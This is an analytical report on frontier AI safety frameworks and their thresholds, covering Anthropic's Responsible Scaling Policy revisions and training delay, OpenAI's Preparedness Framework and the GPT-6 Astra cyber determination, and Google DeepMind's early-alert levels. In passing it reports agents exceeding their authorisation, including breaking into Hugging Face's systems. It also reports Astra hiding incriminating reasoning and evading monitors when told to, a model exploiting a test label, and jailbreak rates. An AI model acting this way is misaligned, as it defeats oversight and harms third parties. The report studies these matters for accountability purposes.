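Some critics of AI companies think the important warnings have already appeared. They argue that a sensible person in 2020 would probably have promised to pause development if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close. Anthropic judged its models' behaviour in the four break-ins to be misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment. The critics conclude that companies should act as if they had made the promise. Since nobody knows which safeguards would be enough, they want companies to stop development until safety researchers agree on some and the companies have put them in place. They also count near misses, because they think companies should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous.

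The best objection is that these promises are written with hindsight. Someone choosing conditions today knows which ones models have met and can leave out the ones they haven't. Official inquiries into disasters have the same bias. Cremer and Whittlestone's list is a fairer test because it was written in 2020. It includes reading comprehension and answering questions about images, which nobody now treats as reasons to halt. They proposed responding to progress with closer monitoring, public debate and preparation, and did not mention a pause.

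People in 2020 may also have misjudged what it would mean for their conditions to be met. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky 2025) gives several examples of experts misjudging which tasks would be hard for AI. The creators of the MATH test thought AI would need new breakthroughs to match people on it, but scores rose sharply soon afterwards with only minor changes in method. An economics professor bet in early 2023 that no AI would reliably get an A in his exam before 2029, and conceded three months later. Experts who were this wrong about how hard a task was could also be wrong about how dangerous a system that could do it would be.

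The critics reasonably reply that if people can always dismiss a threshold as naive once a model reaches it, no threshold will ever constrain anyone. This is a good reason to ask companies to explain in writing why a sign that once looked alarming no longer does. But it doesn't justify an indefinite pause, which is an extremely expensive response to a condition that nobody tested or agreed on beforehand. The argument is stronger for deception than for test scores, because a model that misleads its developers makes every other test of it less reliable.

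### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index has stayed useful as a measure of AI while scores on it rose quickly. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the measure in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

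The index avoids several weaknesses of the other indicators. It is easy to understand, it measures work that somebody wanted, and the first score left plenty of room for improvement. But it doesn't measure unemployment, and a score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean that AI can replace 41.3 percent of workers. Freelance projects are only a small part of the economy, and a client may still prefer to hire a person.

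The index has no trigger score at which a government must review unemployment benefits or a company must delay a model. Anthropic published the latest result in a product announcement, where the most obvious people to act on it are customers choosing which model to buy.

One reason to leave it that way is that nobody knows which score would mean that many people were about to lose their jobs. But a government could attach a small step to the index, such as a review of support for freelancers once an agent passes 20 percent. It would also have to check the scores often, because an official who looked only in October 2025 and November 2026 would have seen the best result go from 2.5 percent to more than 40 percent.

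## What happened as Anthropic's models neared its thresholds?

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework from any AI company. The policy attached responses to some of Anthropic's indicators. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place, and it would pause training or release if they weren't ready. These commitments covered dangers that didn't yet exist, since Anthropic's models then did little more than answer questions in a chat window.

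Anthropic has tested its models against the thresholds ever since, and in 2025 it strengthened its safeguards because the tests could no longer rule out a danger. It has revised the policy eight times. In February 2026, when its models were nearing further thresholds, it dropped the promise to pause.

### Karnofsky's weapons example

Holden Karnofsky, who later sketched the six tripwires, worked with METR in 2023 to define policies of this kind and argue for them in public. In September 2024 he explained the general idea in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, borrowing the term "if-then commitment" from another paper. He thought such commitments could appeal both to people who expected dangerous AI soon and to people who thought it was far off. The first group would expect safeguards soon, and the second would expect companies to run some tests and otherwise carry on as before.

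His main example is chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make them, and very few of those people want to. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser, answering questions and looking at photographs of the work, would give many more people the ability.

The company first defines the tripwire, in this case a model's ability to guide a novice to a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggested that the novice might have about $50,000 and six months, and that the model's advice might have to give a better than 10 percent chance of success.

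The company then makes two promises about any model that crosses the tripwire. It will release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It will also guard the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone with the weights can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A company that can't keep both promises must not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky thought this would probably mean pausing development once there were signs that the tripwire was near.

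The company then has to find out how close its models are to the tripwire. Nobody can ask novices to make a real weapon, and trials with harmless laboratory tasks, like the later one with 153 novices, are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as written questions about biology. Answering them is far easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably well below the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not have crossed it. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests showed that a model was close to the tripwire.

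The company can test the safeguards with a red team, a group of people who try to defeat them, and accept the safeguards only if the team fails.

Karnofsky hoped that outside auditors and industry standards would follow within a couple of years, and then regulation. He warned against expecting voluntary commitments alone to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause, which would release a company if a rival that had made no such commitment was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause makes it easier for companies to sign up, but it weakens the commitment when competition makes it hardest to keep.

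### The first year of tests

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. During the first year, Anthropic kept its models under ASL-2. ASL-3 was a stricter set of safeguards for models that could, for example, substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it didn't yet know what models at those levels would require.

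In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several shortfalls. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to show the safety buffer the policy called for, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. It had also replaced some tasks in its autonomy tests without first updating the policy, which it considered ambiguous on this point.

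These disclosures are good evidence that monitoring took place. Anthropic could report being three days late only because it had a timetable, and hardly any of the foresight programmes published a list of their own lapses. But Anthropic was judging its own compliance, and outsiders could not easily check its conclusion that the shortfalls posed minimal risk.

The three-day delay was trivial. The weak testing techniques were more serious, because a determined user might have drawn more capability out of a model than the testers did. The missing buffer mattered most for lead time, because without it a reassuring result was evidence about the model Anthropic had just tested but much weaker evidence about the next one.

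Anthropic dealt with some of these problems by changing the rules. Version 2.0 of the policy, published at the same time, allowed six months between rounds of tests, because rushing had made earlier tests worse. It dropped the sixfold buffer because nobody could yet measure one with confidence. It also downgraded a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Reaching it would now lead to more testing and faster preparation instead of automatically requiring ASL-3.

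Each of the three changes had a sensible reason, and keeping every rule from 2023 would have meant testing for some of the wrong things. But all three gave Anthropic more freedom, and nobody outside the company had to approve them.

### ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 as a precaution. It could no longer confidently rule out that a model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it hadn't established that any had.

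The main addition was a set of classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and a model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic's plans, published seven months earlier, also included controls on who could use a model with fewer restrictions, slower checks of past conversations, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules. In its explanation of the third version of the policy, the company credits the policy with pushing it to develop these safeguards (Anthropic, 2026).

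Anthropic completed all five stages of follow-up in this case. It wrote down the threshold, assigned staff to test for it, measured repeatedly, reported the results to decision-makers, and then did roughly what it had promised. Anthropic described the burden on its operations as reasonable. If the alarm was false, the company lost some money and effort on safeguards that it would probably have needed for later models anyway.

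But Anthropic also changed the standard in the month it took effect. Version 2.2, dated 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. The argument is plausible, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier standard on time.

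Two months earlier, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. The same policy revision clarified which capabilities would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, but the company had still left ASL-4 largely undefined when it activated ASL-3.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

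By February 2026, Anthropic was calling the uncertainty it had faced over biological weapons a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, or use those results to argue strongly that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such trials lag behind the models.

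Karnofsky's account of quick tests explains the problem, which is like having a river gauge at Guerneville that stops at 25 feet. Officials could measure a low river exactly, but once the water passed 25 feet, they could not tell whether it had reached the 32-foot flood stage.

A cautious company can still act in these circumstances, as Anthropic did in 2025, but persuading others is harder. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and other companies to act too. Instead it found that its own uncertainty made its case weak. The Dutch Signal Group had a similar difficulty when it warned a sceptical ministry about sea level rise.

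The same problem then appeared in AI research. Since March 2025 the policy had contained two thresholds for AI research capabilities. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

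On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. But it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a good way to handle an unclear reading, because the company did something close to what the threshold required without first settling whether the model had crossed it.

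### Version 3.0

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say their main concern is the loss of the pause commitment. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version left that language out.

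In its place, Anthropic made two lists, one of what it planned to do regardless of its competitors and one of what it thought the whole industry should do. The first includes keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. The second includes security good enough to stop hackers working for states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had earlier presented some measures on the second list as its own commitments, but now declined to promise them unless others did the same.

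The new policy also merged the two thresholds for AI research and kept only the higher one, which applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic removed the lower threshold two weeks after admitting that it was hard to rule out that a model had reached it. This also removed the duty to write an affirmative case at that point.

The work itself continued, although the timing looks bad. The policy introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover what its models can do, how its safeguards work, how much risk remains and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. They also cover some models that only its staff can use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August argues at length, in eight claims, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. This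 argument is much like an affirmative case, although the policy no longer requires one before Anthropic goes ahead.

The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. The company grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as hard commitments. One goal was to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. This is better follow-up than most pandemic exercises received, but the goals are preparedness tasks, so completing them gives little information about how dangerous the models have become.

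### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It had also expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it might need later were also more than any single company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

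Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. The more expensive the required response, the more tempting it is to decide that the evidence falls just short. Any company that tests its own models and pays for the response has this conflict of interest, and an ambiguous test makes it easier to give in to the temptation.

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. They had understood the pause commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it. But the written policy allowed exceptions. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version had a much broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer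 had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also argue for regulation to the US government.

The escape clause is only a partial defence. Anthropic said in its new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals went on, had "not yet arisen", so it could have kept the commitment and used the clause if that situation arose. Williams and Freund think this would have been worse than openly dropping a promise it wouldn't honour, because Anthropic would have had to argue that its models added little to the danger from everyone else's, and would have been tempted to argue this even when it was false.

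They were initially rather negative about the new policy but became more positive after studying it, mainly because of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They still worried that Anthropic was largely assessing itself, that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding transparency, and that Anthropic was not pushing for regulation as hard as its own argument implied. The company could also have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

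"Broken" is probably too strong, since Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and there is no clear evidence that it trained or released a model in violation of the pause commitment. But the critics are right about the larger point. An if-then commitment is valuable because it settles the response before the company has much to lose by carrying it out. If a company can withdraw the commitment as that time approaches, outsiders have little reason to rely on the next one. Karnofsky, who had warned in 2024 about the limits of voluntary promises, led the work on version 3.0.

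### Four more versions by July

Anthropic published four more versions of the policy in the next five months. The table lists the main changes in each version since 2023, taken mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Date | What Anthropic did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Made its first if-then commitments |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Doubled the interval between tests; added an AI research threshold; downgraded the one for self-copying |
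| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added one for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the attackers ASL-3 must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment; merged the AI research thresholds; introduced Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that it remained free to pause |
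| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; reduced the number of staff who must receive unredacted Risk Reports |

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. Under it, Anthropic can reach the AI research threshold in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes a lot to AI itself, rather than to more staff or computing power, and seems likely to speed progress further.

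"Doubling" has a specific meaning here. Anthropic's example starts with a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of its methods each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Because such gains multiply, two normal years produce an 81-fold gain, and progress has doubled if that happens in one:

(3 × 3)² = 81

Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to reach the threshold, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. The July revision also excluded a case that had come up in discussion, in which progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Three revisions in the six months to July support this, and make it hard to compare a reading taken in January with one from August.

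### Reaching the AI research threshold

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

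A difference of 0.03 is meaningless when the uncertainty is so large. METR also carried out a broader investigation at Anthropic in the autumn, and its central estimate was again about double the earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the investigation, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 6 November 2026).

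Four days later, on 10 November, Anthropic agreed in a document for investors that it had reached the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold itself. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page at the time. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had warned in its prospectus on 26 October that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it had added that this had happened before, and that it might reach the threshold imminently.

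Acting on an expectation makes sense, just as it makes sense for Sonoma County to order evacuations before the river reaches 32 feet. Test scores reflect how productive research was months ago, when Anthropic was developing the models it is now testing. But anyone can compare a flood forecast with the river the next day, while Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That danger is real, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word and the company's.

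Under the July policy, reaching the threshold does not in itself require a pause. At this level, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, use AI to search those records for threats, and systematically test its models for bad behaviour. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model above the threshold.

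### The November training delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also proposed legislation. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

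Amodei said Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model pursues the aims its developers intend) before training its next generation of models. The company wanted time to improve both. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

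Did any written threshold require this? An appendix to the July policy describes two situations in which Anthropic must delay development if its safeguards fall short, and both involve models above the AI research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

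The first condition is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second would require Anthropic to have strong evidence about safety at all its main rivals, and it has not publicly claimed to have any. A search of the policy, Anthropic's updates to it, the quoted announcement and news reports found no public record of a written threshold that made the delay compulsory. Anthropic most likely used the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April.

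The policy may still have influenced the decision. Anthropic had declared the AI research threshold reached only three weeks before the announcement, and the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which are central to its plans for that threshold. But to meet this report's test for the last stage of follow-up, a decision must refer to the reading, and Amodei's explanation of the delay doesn't mention one. A voluntary delay is better than no delay, but it is less predictable than a trigger, because nobody outside Anthropic could have known in October what would cause this delay or can know now what would cause another.

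The delay may not slow AI down much either. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the model that starts training in January can benefit from six more weeks of ideas. The group expected a larger effect from a less dramatic step in the same essay, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors. If Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, the group estimated that it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

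Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. This is compatible with the forecast, because a company can lose sales and prestige from a delay that barely changes when someone builds a dangerous model. The forecast also leaves out the benefit Anthropic was seeking, since six weeks of security work might prevent a theft even if it slowed nothing down. But the passage announcing the delay doesn't explain how to measure the higher standard. When training begins in January, outsiders will struggle to tell whether Anthropic has met that standard or only waited six weeks.

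## How have OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds worked?

After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI still had a similar one in writing. Its Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger until the company has set out how to control the model. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached this level for hacking. It paused some of the work, tightened its security and released the model less than four weeks later. Google DeepMind has relied more on alerts meant to go off before a model becomes dangerous.

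### What OpenAI promised to do

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

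Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model that reaches High makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards while it is developing such a model, even if it never plans to release it.

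In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many important, well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Taken literally, this lets OpenAI resume development once it has written the standard. Another part of the framework requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Version 2 lists security practices for High models but none for Critical ones, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

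The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share evidence that it has. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception. In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI relied on the strength of its safeguards and did not use its own exception.

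OpenAI first runs automated tests. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each one, a score suggesting that a model may have reached the capability, and can follow up with slower studies by experts. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint for one-year terms. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

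An outside commentary on version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the original's. But it noted that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that they work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because OpenAI can judge for itself whether a risk is sufficiently low, whereas Sonoma County's planners can't reinterpret their 36-foot threshold during a storm.

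The Critical threshold for AI research has a different weakness, which is that one of the two ways to reach it takes months to confirm. A model can reach it by being a better research scientist than any human, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI calls the second a lagging indicator. At its example pace of one generation every four weeks, three more generations could arrive during three months of confirmation. The fivefold speedup is also a much higher bar than Anthropic's, which is a doubling of the rate of progress.

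### Astra and the Critical threshold

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. This gave the company about six months' warning that Critical might be next, but it did not update its Preparedness Framework in that time. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document to explain how it would comply with new laws in California and Europe. The document still described the framework as the foundation of the company's approach.

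On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

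OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was running some training and testing of Astra under the new controls, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. It had also stopped some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI planned to revise the framework. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

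The same announcement describes a much more exact trigger than the framework's. If OpenAI's monitors detect that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, they are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under the framework, uncertainty leads to more discussion rather than a pause. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

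OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the final determination on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any area. The main evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to break through a web browser's defences. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra try the official release, which it broke through in another 12 hours. Astra also broke an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

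The automated tests were less useful. Astra scored 100 percent on one of them, even at its lowest effort setting, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the published flaws.

Results from outside testing were more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", OpenAI could probably have argued that Astra fell just short. Williams and Freund had worried that companies would make this kind of argument when a threshold required a burdensome response, but OpenAI did not make it.

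By then, however, applying the label had fewer consequences for OpenAI. On the day the company declared Astra Critical, it also declared the safeguards good enough for release.

Astra did not reach Critical in the other two areas. In biology, it fell below the indicative threshold on all four of OpenAI's tests of skills related to designing new threats. OpenAI called these thresholds preliminary and had based most of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It was also retiring an older test, partly because early versions of the model had used a label left in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to expect. In AI research, Astra scored 78 percent on a set of real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, below the indicative threshold even for High.

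### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development once it reached Critical. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Its best defence is that the halt never clearly applied. For 25 days Astra was only possibly Critical, and the halt applies to models that have reached Critical. When Astra became definitely Critical, the safeguards were already in place.

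A stricter reader could reply that a company that can't rule out a Critical model, and has no written standard for handling one, should stop until it has written one. Stopping would have matched the purpose of the rule better. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI merely expects to reach Critical, and the company added them within a day. Whether it also satisfied the wording of the halt rule depends on whether the security requirements it drew up in August count as a Critical standard. The April 2025 framework, the latest version one search found, has no such standard to compare them with.

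OpenAI seems to have honored the intent of its promise, but it isn't clear that it met the exact terms. It slowed down, accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research, and restricted the model. But it reached the threshold without the plan that was supposed to be ready by then, and it wrote the missing rules while still developing the model they applied to.

### The terms of release

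OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders agreed. Ordinary users could use the model for general work, but in cybersecurity it was initially limited to defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains. A small group of testers got access to more advanced abilities, and members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders, were to get access later.

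Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for the previous model. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers to catch the requests Astra did not refuse, about one in twelve. Another monitoring system stops tasks in which the model appears to be acting without authorisation. OpenAI warned that this would also interrupt some legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

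OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a weakness in the monitoring on the day of release. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that the model had been following instructions in these tests and was otherwise more likely to respect security limits. That is somewhat reassuring, but it makes the case for release depend more on the model behaving well and less on being able to catch it when it doesn't.

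OpenAI also qualified its evidence that Astra behaved well. In a test that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, the previous model attempted an attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how this test related to Astra's training and to add that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

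### Thresholds and incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded their authorisation several times, most seriously by breaking into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. These incidents overlapped with the discovery that Astra might be Critical, so it is easy to overstate what the threshold achieved.

OpenAI's explanations varied. On 18 August it named both the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down, but told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. On 1 September it said the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to make its training systems more secure. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates this pause to July. If that is right, the pause began before OpenAI had the results that raised the alarm about Astra, so the threshold can't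 have caused it.

| What OpenAI did in 2026 | Most likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| Suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks, reported on 20 July | Failures in use that its tests had missed |
| Paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules, from 7 August | The Critical threshold |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools, from 7 August | The Critical threshold |
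| Held back its largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Limited access to Astra's hacking abilities, from 3 September | The Critical threshold |
| Paused training and testing of its most capable models in late September | A further security incident |

The July suspension shows the risk of relying on capability thresholds alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's own staff revealed new kinds of failure that its standard tests had not caught. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures. The model hadn't crossed a listed threshold, and staff noticed the problem only because they were using the model.

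No capability threshold triggered the September pause either. OpenAI had written a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the training run was safe. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When this proved false on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the run, and it later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The Preparedness Framework would have required only a review of the safeguards.

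A failed assumption is in some ways a better trigger than "Critical". Whether an assumption has failed is a yes-or-no question that staff can answer quickly, and the response is fairly obvious. The condition for starting again was much vaguer. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and outsiders can't measure its confidence.

OpenAI did make the assumption harder to break. By 23 October it had resumed training without live internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, describes using the company's strongest models to attack the new defences and look for remaining weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company could stop a job's output within 35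 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI also began to turn the practice into a rule. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that companies should have structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run of this type. These were early guidelines, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to implement them.

Competitors did not treat OpenAI's pauses as a signal to stop. In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later, Anthropic delayed its next training run.

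### Google DeepMind's early alerts

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google added no safeguards. The February 2025 version had levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research and models that deceive their overseers. A model would reach one of the cyberattack levels if it could make high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. Google added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

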